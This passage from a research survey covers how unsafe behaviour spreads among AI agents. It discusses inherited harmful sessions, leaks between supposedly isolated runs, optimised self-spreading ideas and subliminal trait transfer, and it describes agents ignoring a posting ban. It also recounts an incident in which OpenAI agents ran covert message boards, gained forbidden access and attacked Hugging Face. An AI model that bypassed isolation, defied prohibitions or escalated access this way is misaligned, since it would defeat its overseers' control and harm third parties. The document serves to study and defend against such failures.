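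A mutation that is very rare in any one agent can be almost certain to occur somewhere in a large group. Suppose an agent starts something unsafe once in 100,000 decisions. If 1,000 agents make 50 decisions each, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 39%. With 10,000 agents, the chance is over 99%.

How far a strategy then spreads depends on the reproduction number, which in the simplest version of the model is $R_0=dq$. Here $d$ is the number of other agents that receive the strategy from an affected agent before that agent recovers, and $q$ is the probability that a recipient adopts it. If $d=2$ and $q=0.4$, then $R_0=0.8$, which is below the epidemic threshold of one, and an outbreak reaches $1/(1-0.8)=5$ agents on average, including the first. If $q$ is 0.6 instead, $R_0$ is 1.2 and the outbreak can spread through much of the population. Training agents to start unsafe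 strategies less often reduces the number of outbreaks but not how far each one spreads.

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 20 scenarios, such as releasing software or handling a refund, to test how readily agents continue unsafe work. In each scenario the agent has four tools. Two inspect the situation, one would cause harm, and one would finish the job safely. The agent receives a normal task, a direct request to do the harmful thing, or an unfinished session in which another agent has been working towards the same harmful goal. The researchers wrote the unfinished sessions with a model whose tendency to refuse had been weakened. A log that the agent could not alter recorded whether it carried out the harmful action itself. The table gives the share of scenarios in which it did.

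| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The Qwen model wrote the unsafe sessions, so its high scores are weak evidence about ordinary models, and the other three models' results are more informative. With DeepSeek, nine scenarios changed from no harm under the direct request to harm with inherited work, and none changed the other way, which would happen by chance about once in 250 times. The evidence for GLM-5.3-Flash is weaker, with seven scenarios changing to harm and one changing the other way. So a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests can badly underestimate how often it will continue another agent's harmful work.

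Each model did each scenario only once per condition. Finding no harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 14%, so the test cannot detect the rare failures that would start an outbreak. Lack of harm can also be misleading. When the researchers gave DeepSeek only part of the unsafe session, it caused no harm in 60 trials but never completed the job safely. It ran out of time in 22 trials and left the other 38 unresolved.

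Wu and colleagues say that they did not show a self-sustaining cascade. No agent in the benchmark passed the work on to a third agent. Estimating $R_0$ would require the number of contacts and the time to recovery in a real deployment, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Its harm rate isn't exactly $q$, because an agent might pass on an unsafe plan without carrying it out.

### Hidden paths between separate runs

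Contagion also needs a path from one agent to another. Companies and researchers often test thousands of agents in parallel, each on its own task, and assume that the agents cannot communicate. Wu and colleagues examined 14 such deployments in public code repositories to check this assumption.

Some systems for running or testing agents did not fully separate one run from another. With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, two supposedly separate containers shared a network, and a program in one could read three newly written messages from the other. Turning off the receiving container's network stopped this. The scoring program for SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, used the same workspace for repeated attempts at a task, so one attempt could overwrite another's files. Some web-browsing tests gave agents the same accounts on the same sites, where one agent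 might read what another had written earlier. Other systems kept runs apart. Harbor, for example, gave each run its own network, and a direct connection between two runs failed.

The researchers sent the messages themselves and told the receiving program where to look, without involving a language model. The audit therefore shows that agents could have communicated, but it did not test whether they would have found the path on their own. The main lesson for operators is that separate task numbers and containers do not establish that agents are isolated. An operator can test isolation more directly by writing a random marker in one run and trying to read it from another, including one that starts after the first has ended. Without this test, the operator's map of which agents can contact each other may be missing some links.

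### Ideas that pass through several agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) followed behaviours through more than one handover. They define a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They used an automated search to generate many candidates and keep those that spread best, rather than waiting for one to arise naturally. The results therefore show what a deliberately optimised idea can do.

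In their first setting, six agents worked on a coding project. The researchers planted one of four ideas in one agent, which could only send messages. At the end, a language model read the other five agents' private notes and counted an agent as affected only if its notes clearly promoted the idea. Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were fairly harmless. The other two were world dominance by one country and the dominance of AI over people.

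The harmless ideas spread in almost every model. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Affected Gemini agents often dropped their coding tasks and tried to make the idea outlast the session, and some planned together to exclude agents that had not joined. They seldom did anything more dangerous, though in one of 20 trials they probed the computer system around their workspace.

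Spread also depended on the shape of the network. In one version, the first agent could write to all the others. In another, it could write to only one agent, which could then reach the rest, and the idea usually got no further than that agent. But the researchers had optimised the ideas in the first network, which may explain part of the difference.

The second setting was a chain of short meetings. Two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each and then lost their memory of the conversation, keeping only their files. If the new agent's files would lead it to pass the behaviour on, it then met agents that had not yet encountered the behaviour.

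Here the researchers also tested four actions, from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at rates that stayed roughly constant from one meeting to the next. When an affected agent had the behaviour in its standing instructions, which these agents could edit, 55% of its meetings produced another affected agent, compared with 17% when the behaviour was only in an ordinary file. To keep the reproduction number above one, each affected agent must meet at least two new agents at the 55% rate, or six at the 17% rate. An operator could probably reduce spread a good deal by preventing agents from rewriting their own standing instructions.

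Ideas often changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about the agents' dependence on American technology became one about their dependence on a Linux computer, and the new version spread just as well. An operator searching for the original message would have missed the later version and might have concluded that the outbreak was over.

Models that resisted one kind of behaviour did not always resist another. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI dominance in the coding project, but in the chains it was about as susceptible to the planted actions as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune even as the first agent. It removed the planted instructions from its own file and warned the agent it met.

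Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to each new agent's instructions stopped the actions almost completely. The warning still worked when the researchers repeated their search specifically to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the affected one to remove the behaviour. Giving agents a task also reduced spread, mainly because affected agents worked on the task instead of passing the behaviour on. A task is less reliable protection than the warning, because the behaviour may still be in the agent's files when the task is finished.

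The chains were in some ways an easy environment for spread. The agents started with little to do, and the system connected each of them to another agent that was ready to talk. When the researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they searched for ideas that spread well through posts alone and found none. Agents were more suspicious there, and unrelated posts crowded out the planted one. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but limited at present, though they note that a more thorough search might find ideas that spread better.

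### A message board that nobody assigned

In these chains the researchers introduced the agents to each other. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested whether agents would start using a shared channel without being told to. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds reported incidents offline and runs each one beside a control that lacks only the suspected cause. One incident was the July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents set up a message board during an evaluation.

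In the replication, 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in separate containers. Half of them could not finish because they lacked a decryption key, which, according to a note in their workspace, had gone to another agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a message board, and no rule prohibited its use. All 35 agents without a key read others' posts on the board, and 11 of them asked for a key there, the first 62 seconds into the run. In the control, the board was still running, but the same line of the file listed a read-only copy of a software archive instead, and none of the 70 agents posted.

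The comparison is good evidence that listing the board led agents to use it, but weaker evidence that they learned to use it from one another. All 35 had the same problem and the same line in a file, so each of the 11 might have posted even if the board had been empty. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving some agents a board that hid other agents' posts.

The agents also got nothing from the board, because none of the 233 agents that held keys across the runs opened it. The replication therefore covers only the first step of the incident, in which stuck agents ask for help on a channel that nobody assigned to them, and not the later attack on another company.

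In another run, the instructions prohibited messages to other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted, so an operator can't rely on such a rule. The share was higher than in the first run, but the rule may not be the reason, because this run also had more agents and an extra sentence about scoring.

Agents may respond better when they learn what will go wrong than when they learn only what they may not do, which could explain why a prohibition failed here while a warning worked so well against mind viruses. Other tests by Wang and colleagues suggest this. The researchers took the incidents that the models had repeated most often and added a note after each tool output. With a neutral note, harm occurred in 83% to 98% of sessions, depending on the model. A note that named both the hazard and its consequence reduced this to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to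 at most 62% for the other four models. When the user's message repeated the rule, harm occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions. These incidents mostly involved a single agent, so the explanation still needs to be tested on a shared board.

### Traits that inspection misses

In all the experiments above, a person who read the messages and files could in principle have seen what was spreading. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, is harder to see. In it, a student model picks up its teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait.

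*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* repeats the original experiment with number sequences and extends it to traits such as a fondness for a particular politician. The researchers train one student model on 10,000 filtered sequences from a teacher with the trait, and a control student on sequences from a teacher without it. Both students then answer neutral questions. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the student of the Trump-favouring teacher named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

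Inspecting the numbers did not reveal the trait. A simple classifier separating a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves, and almost absent in another model, Ministral 8B. With some animals, such as elephants and dogs, Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite.

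Capabilities can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model trained to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and a student, which was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on those answers. The student became better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the original model's 26.6% accuracy. So a fleet might gain useful skills this way as well as unwanted traits, and the operator might not notice either.

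Cloud and colleagues found that the effect through numbers required the teacher and student to share a base model. A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose both start from the same weights and the teacher's training then changes them by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output on some piece of text. On that text the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

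$$\Delta\cdot\eta J^\top J\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

Whatever the text is about, the student's weights therefore either move at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's did or do not move at all. This argument does not apply if the two models started from different weights, because a change that makes one model favor pandas may do something else in the other. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further, arguing that a shared starting point is necessary.

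Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict this stronger claim in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained tens of thousands of small student models, paired them with different teachers, and counted how often a student showed a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but in Pythia it made the effect much stronger.

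*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this by arguing that the student learns an internal direction corresponding to the trait, and that part of this direction is specific to each model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that the effect is strongest with a shared base model, but that there is decent evidence of transfer without one. Tang and colleagues also found the effect without LoRA, the training method to which an earlier paper had attributed it.

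Better statistics might detect the trait in some models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number appeared as often as in the originals, which removed any pattern in the order. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, which means that much of the signal was in how often each number occurred. In OLMo, only 5% to 36% remained. An operator could look for unusual frequencies, but would need comparable data from a model without the trait.

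Filtering is even less useful in a common form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities for each next word. These probabilities can transmit a trait even when the text never mentions it. Preferences passed from teacher to student this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Most of these detailed experiments tested harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours. They used models with about 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that damaged the student's command of language. The effect could be weaker or stronger in the large models that companies deploy.

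A fleet of identical agents that trains on its own members' experience meets the condition under which transfer is strongest. If one agent has acquired an odd trait, the operator has to think of testing the newly trained model for it, and may have to compare that model with a control model. Records of which agent produced which data would help, because an operator who learns that one agent was faulty can then retrain without any of its data, including data that looked harmless.

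### Choosing who sees whom

Operators can also try to steer a group by choosing what its members see. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play six games for 20 rounds each. The agents could not send messages. By default, each saw only its own past moves and a summary of the group's last result. A manager could add links that let one agent see another's earlier moves, but not its rewards.

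In three of the games, what attracted each agent was broadly good for the group. In one of these, the agents had to agree on a sum, and in another, any agent's discovery helped everyone. In the other three games, individual and group interests conflicted at least partly. In the public-goods game, for example, everyone gains from a common pot, but each agent does better by leaving the contributions to others. Another of these games involved a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded.

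More links generally helped the group or made no difference in the first three games, and generally hurt it in the other three. In the public-goods game, the group did best with no links. The split between the two sets of three was as clear as possible with only six games, but even a perfect split would occur by chance one time in 20. One of the games served as a check, since the agents coordinated well in it whatever they could see.

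Ilami and Heydari describe the mechanism with a simple equation. If $\mathbf a^t$ lists the agents' actions in round $t$,

$$\mathbf a^{t+1}=\eta\,\theta^*\mathbf 1+\bigl[(1-\eta-\kappa)I+\kappa M\bigr]\mathbf a^t.$$

Each round, an agent moves a fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards the average of the agents it sees, calculated with the matrix $M$, and a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a target $\theta^*$ based on the game's feedback. If $\kappa=0.3$ and $\eta=0$, an agent that contributes 10 and sees others contribute 4 on average will contribute 8.2 in the next round.

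However, the equation cannot explain why more visibility made agents less generous. If every agent sees and is seen by the same number of others, copying lowers the generosity of the generous agents by as much as it raises that of the selfish ones, so the average stays the same. Ilami and Heydari acknowledge that the direction of the change must come from how the agents behave. The rules of the game alone do not determine the effect of visibility, so an operator would have to test a new group of agents before deciding what to show them.

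They then kept the number of links at 40 and changed only the arrangement. This mattered much more in the three games where the agents' interests conflicted than in the three where they agreed, where it hardly mattered. In the games with conflicting interests, a well-mixed network was safer than two tightly linked clusters with a narrow bridge between them, which was always the worst arrangement. Each cluster could settle into a harmful habit with little influence from the other.

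This seems to contradict *Mind Viruses*, where a narrow connection kept a harmful idea from spreading. The results probably differ because the harmful behaviour had different origins. In *Mind Viruses*, the idea was planted in one agent and had to pass through the connection to reach the others. In the public-goods game, every agent already had a reason to contribute less, so dividing the group could not prevent the behaviour. Isolating teams as a precaution may therefore contain a fault that begins in one place but make it harder to correct one that every agent is prone to.

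All 1,080 games used one small model, with 12 repetitions of each setting. Larger models may react differently, and real agents can usually both watch and talk to each other.

### How few agents can change a convention

A few agents that stick to one convention can sometimes make all the others adopt it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents met in pairs and succeeded if they used the same convention. After a population had settled on one, the researchers added committed agents that always used another. The whole population switched if the share of committed agents was above a certain threshold, and otherwise ended up in a mixed state.

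That share was only 2% in some populations running Llama-3-70B-Instruct but 67% in some running Llama-2-70b-Chat. It also depended on the convention, because models are more likely to choose some conventions than others even before any agent has tried to influence them. Agents running Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct sometimes abandoned a convention they were less likely to choose, even with no committed agents in the population.

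A simple model shows how a small preference can make such a large difference. Suppose each ordinary agent remembers its last five partners and uses the new convention if at least three of them did. In a large, well-mixed population, the new convention takes over once committed agents make up more than about 16.5% of the total. At first they convince only agents that have recently met several of them, but each convert then helps convince others. If two partners out of five are enough, the threshold falls to about 3%, and if it takes four, it rises to about 40%.

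Language-model agents need not follow any such rule. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), a study of simpler simulated agents, cites assessments that find language-model agents inconsistent and biased in social simulations. It also cites experiments with people in which researchers could predict the tipping point from measurable features of the group. If the same is true of AI agents, no single percentage would apply to every population, but an operator could estimate the threshold for a particular one in advance.

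*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) measures the smallest share of committed agents that overturns a population's convention in at least half of 200 runs. The researchers test changes both away from and toward the convention the model tends to choose, and place the committed agents among the best-connected members, among the least connected or at random. An operator could use the same test to find out which good habits an outsider could easily overturn.

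### Whether the lever also serves an intruder

Committed agents need no authority over the others. An operator who wants 10,000 agents to adopt a safer way of naming files could add about 205 that always use it, if the threshold is 2%. Anyone else who could add a similar number could change the convention back, if the threshold in that direction were also low. The threshold is a share of the enlarged population, so at 67% either of them would have to add more than 20,000 agents. Which of them needs fewer agents depends on the model's preferences, so an operator whose rule goes against those preferences would probably have to keep enforcing it.

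The other methods favour the operator more clearly. Choosing which agents see each other's moves requires control of the platform, and warning all the agents at once requires control of their instructions. An intruder without this access has to act through the agents they can reach, and the experiments on mind viruses suggest that many such attempts will fail within a few steps. But an intruder who gains control of the platform has the same tools as the operator and could also remove the warning.

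Operators lose some of this advantage if they rely on agents to pass a correction along, because agents could change it as they retell it, as they did with the message about American technology. Writing the correction directly to every agent is safer. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an operator may also have to reset most of the affected agents at once. If the operator resets them one by one, those still affected can pass the behaviour back to those already reset.

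## Field studies of open agent communities: Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which Papadopoulos and colleagues copied for one of their tests. Unlike in the experiments described so far, nobody chose the agents or decided which of them could contact one another. The site opened on 28 January 2026 and resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic forums called submolts, comment and vote on other agents' posts, and can send direct messages. People may read the site but are not supposed to post.

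### How agents use the site

Each agent has an owner, who usually runs it with OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps the agent active on the owner's computer. The owner writes files that describe the agent's personality and rules, and the agent can keep notes in a memory file. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent joins by loading a Moltbook skill, which tells it to fetch a checklist from the site's server at regular intervals and follow it. The agent looks through the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next visit. The interval was a few hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February.

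Moltbook has far fewer active agents than registered ones. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) found posts or comments from only 55,932 agents over two weeks.

### Exchanges that look like teaching

For *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) collected 68,228 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. Removing spam left 28,683 posts by 4,217 agents. The researchers counted a post as procedural if its title contained a word such as "skill", "build" or "guide". The 1,755 procedural posts averaged 181 comments, compared with 51 for posts that fitted no category. But one tutorial, on turning a doctor's daily newsletter into a podcast, received 74,000 comments, nearly a quarter of all comments on procedural posts.

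Two of the researchers also read 138 comments from five threads and sorted them into eight categories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Of the comments, 22% confirmed the value of a post, 18% built on it, 12% applied it, 8% asked a question, 7% reflected on thinking or memory, and 5% criticised bad behaviour. The rest were spam (19%) or in languages other than English (9%).

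The roughly 17 comments that applied what a post said come closest to evidence of learning. One of them was "Saving this to my local learnings". If the agent did save the lesson, it could use it in later sessions, but a language model can easily write that sentence without saving anything. Chen and colleagues report text resembling peer learning and some signs that agents changed what they did, but make no claim about understanding.

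The group's larger study, *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026), examined 231,080 posts and 1.55 million comments up to 16 February. It classified the posts by keywords and checked the method against 220 human-coded posts. Statements outnumbered questions by about nine to one, so there was a good deal of teaching on the site, but few agents asked to be taught. 93% of comments were separate responses rather than parts of a conversation, and the average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first 11 days to 1.7 in the last week.

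### Tests of whether agents change

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for changes in agents after contact. They used a language model to turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects have similar lists. When an agent commented on a post with embedding $v^*$, they compared the agent's own 20 posts before the comment with its 20 posts after it:

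$$\Delta=\frac1{20}\sum_{p\in\text{after}}\cos(v_p,v^*)-\frac1{20}\sum_{p\in\text{before}}\cos(v_p,v^*).$$

$\Delta$ would usually be positive if agents tended to take up the ideas they commented on, but its values centred on zero. They looked much the same when the researchers replaced the target with a random post from the same day. In another test, the researchers took ten posts by one agent and checked whether its next ten moved towards the most upvoted of them and away from the least upvoted. The results matched those from shuffled votes.

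These tests are good evidence that agents did not generally start writing like the posts they answered, but weaker evidence that agents learned nothing. If a lesson appeared in one of the next 20 posts and raised that post's similarity to the target from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta$ would be only 0.03. An agent could also learn to handle passwords more safely without changing what it posts about.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a month of activity by 148,000 agents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards and converge on each community's norms.

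A community can, however, become more uniform without any of its members changing. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 submolts over 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in eight. But the agents that were active for at least ten weeks did not become significantly more alike in any of those 12. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to the submolt they had chosen (0.47 on average) than to a random alternative (0.34). Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks rather than 3.4. This suggests that the submolts became more uniform mostly through sorting, though agents could also have read a submolt before posting and adapted their first post to it.

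The structure of conversations gave agents little chance to learn from replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments made up to 9 March. They found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, and that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. Half of the first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post. Authors may still have read the replies, since reading leaves no public trace.

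### A post that teaches and an agent that has learned

One popular post reported that an agent had scanned 286 downloadable skills and found one that posed as a weather tool and stole its users' credentials. The post contains useful information whether or not any agent learns from it. An agent that read the post has learned from it if the agent now checks skills before installing them and would not have done so otherwise. Agents install skills on their owners' computers, not on Moltbook, so even thousands of comments promising to be careful would be weak evidence of learning.

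To show learning, researchers would need to observe the same agents on tasks outside Moltbook before and after they saw the warning post, and compare them with similar agents that never saw it. Suppose 40% of the agents in each group check a new skill at the start. A week later, 70% of the agents that saw the post do so, compared with 45% of the others. If the researchers assigned agents to the groups at random, the post accounts for 25 of the 30 percentage points that the first group gained.

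Laboratory studies have used parts of this test. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) records a model's decision, shows it another model's opinion and asks again. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gives agents running the same model the same task and varies the message from a peer. Of the agents running DeepSeek, 78.3% cheated when the peer was silent, 98.3% when it sent a message in favour of cheating, and 45.0% when it sent an honest one. The two Claude models never cheated, although more than 90% of their agents read the message in favour of cheating. An average across Moltbook agents could therefore combine some that are easy to influence with others that are not.

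Researchers can also remove a lesson from an agent's memory and see whether the agent loses the ability. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents explored a simulated world of blocks and kept written memories. When researchers searched one agent's files and deleted every mention of a trick for making extra blocks, the agent built two towers on average instead of six, while its scores on three other goals did not change. The same method could show whether a note saved from Moltbook affects an agent's work, but only if the agent's owner gives researchers access to its files.

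### Owners, duplicates and shared models

Even if an agent changed after reading a post, its owner might have caused the change. Ning Li tried to detect human prompting from the timing of each agent's posts, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts about every four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the first group and 54.8% in the second. Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention, including the agents' invented religion, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

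Chen and colleagues, by contrast, estimated from posting patterns and profiles that people steered only 15–20% of active posters. Timing cannot show whether a person is steering an agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study kept irregular schedules, but many acted less than a minute apart, which suggests scripts rather than people typing. A regular schedule doesn't show that an agent is acting independently either, because its owner can write instructions that determine what it says on every visit.

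Owners can also carry lessons from one agent to another. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners whose agents produced unusually varied posts tended to supply wide-ranging material and revise it when the output became repetitive. If an owner reads a good tip on Moltbook and adds it to the agent's instructions, the public record will look the same as if the agent had learned from the post.

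Duplicate accounts can make one person's decision look like the spread of an idea. Ning Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million registered agents. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the two-week sample. In *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of malicious activity, two spam campaigns reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. However, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly every X account linked to an agent controlled just one. This finding and Wiz's may both be right, since most registered agents never posted and one person can have several X accounts.

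Agents that run on the same model can also behave alike without any contact. In Anthropic's test, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same branch name. On Moltbook, an update to a popular model could change thousands of agents on the same day, which would look like rapid adoption. Li, Han and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting each week's platform-wide average from the embeddings, and 32 of the 42 submolts still became more uniform. Subtracting the average removes changes common to all agents, but not changes confined to agents that run on one model.

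Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, avoided some of these problems by putting 13 of their own agents on Moltbook for a week. Four agents that differed only in their personality files averaged between 9 and 261 words per contribution. Agents that differed only in their model averaged between 92 and 216 words. Each setting had only one agent, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. But researchers who run their own agents know each one's model and instructions, and could use the same approach to test the effect of a particular post.

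### The checklist as a means of control

The clearest changes in behaviour followed changes to the site's instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of these instructions to identify six changes and compared activity before and after each. On 8 February, the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, the site added a checklist with an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect. After it became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose, but only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

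No group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison. The February limit shows that the site could restrict agents, but it isn't evidence that they had learned anything. Still, the pattern fits the earlier theory of shared stores, because every agent that fetched the checklist was one step away from whoever wrote it.

This control was imprecise. On 25 February, the site began requiring agents to solve a puzzle before their posts became visible, and relaxed its advice on following other agents. In the next week, daily posts rose by 160% and the share marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Because both changes came at once, the data cannot show which caused the increases.

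### What public visibility revealed

Because the posts were public, outsiders could trace ideas to the first accounts that posted them, measure the effect of new rules and find dangerous content. *When Agents Talk*, for example, identified 3,378 malicious posts among 228,684, some of which tried to steal credentials or persuade agents to install untrusted skills. But the researchers could not see how many agents had followed the instructions in these posts.

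Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) note in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* that researchers generally do not know the agents' models, prompts or memory systems. Outsiders also cannot see direct messages, what an agent read without responding, or what it did after reading. Researchers disagree about whether the agents remember anything between visits. Li, Han and colleagues say the agents appear to have no explicit memory of their past, while Chen and colleagues describe memory files that grow from session to session. OpenClaw provides such a file, but how much an agent saves in it probably depends on its settings.

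Chen's group compared copies of the public record from 9 and 16 February and found that the platform had deleted 57,093 posts, about 87% of which matched spam keywords. A researcher who started collecting data a week later would have missed most of this episode.

### The platform since the spring

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The largest later collections all start in January and give these totals:

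| Collected up to | Study | Active accounts | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues | 120,852 | 1.31 million | 6.7 million |
| 6 May | Li, Han and colleagues | 179,062 | 3.11 million | 1.7 million |
| 15 June | Lai and colleagues | 181,585 | 3.03 million | 10.4 million |
| 31 July | Di Ciocco and colleagues | 183,565 | 3.25 million | 17.7 million |

The totals for posts and comments sometimes fall from one row to the next because some collections are more complete than others. The account totals include every agent that was ever active, so their slow growth after May suggests few new agents were joining, but doesn't show how many had left. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) gives the most recent count, about 185,000 active agents, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

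Lai and colleagues followed 30,076 agents that posted on a regular schedule. Over the weeks, each agent's posts became less varied and slightly more like the closest posts by other agents. Li, Han and colleagues found that random pairs of posts from different submolts became less alike up to May. Both can be true because posts can form tighter groups while the groups move apart. Neither result shows whether the agents influenced one another. In communities with more agents whose posts were unusually varied, everyone else's posts were also more varied. This could mean that agents pick up ideas from one another or that owners with similar interests choose the same communities.

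## Incident investigations: the OpenAI agents' message boards of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing repeatedly found ways to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them separate. In July, about 700 of them used one such message board to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could read the messages and also OpenAI's transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. On Moltbook, researchers could see what agents posted but not what they did afterwards.

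Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### From the first note to the alarm

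The first board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a protein database file it needed to finish its task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in an internal service from which agents install software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the service, so they didn't have to break into anything.

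These were the main events of the next ten weeks:

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note | |
| About 26 May | Reached the open internet, partly with information from the board | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test but let the test continue |
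| 4–6 July | Overloaded the software service until it failed | Responders found that agents had administrator access and rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
| 8 July | Started new boards | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to the agents and, a day later, to the link with Hugging Face |

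The agents that started the new boards were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve secret data, called the flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

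### What the investigators had to work with

Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main July board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. An earlier selection of about 285 transcripts had covered only about 30% of the activity, so the investigation would have been much weaker if OpenAI had not invited them back for more data.

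Even for the larger set, OpenAI selected only transcripts of agents that had used the board, so the investigators could not compare these agents with those that never found it.

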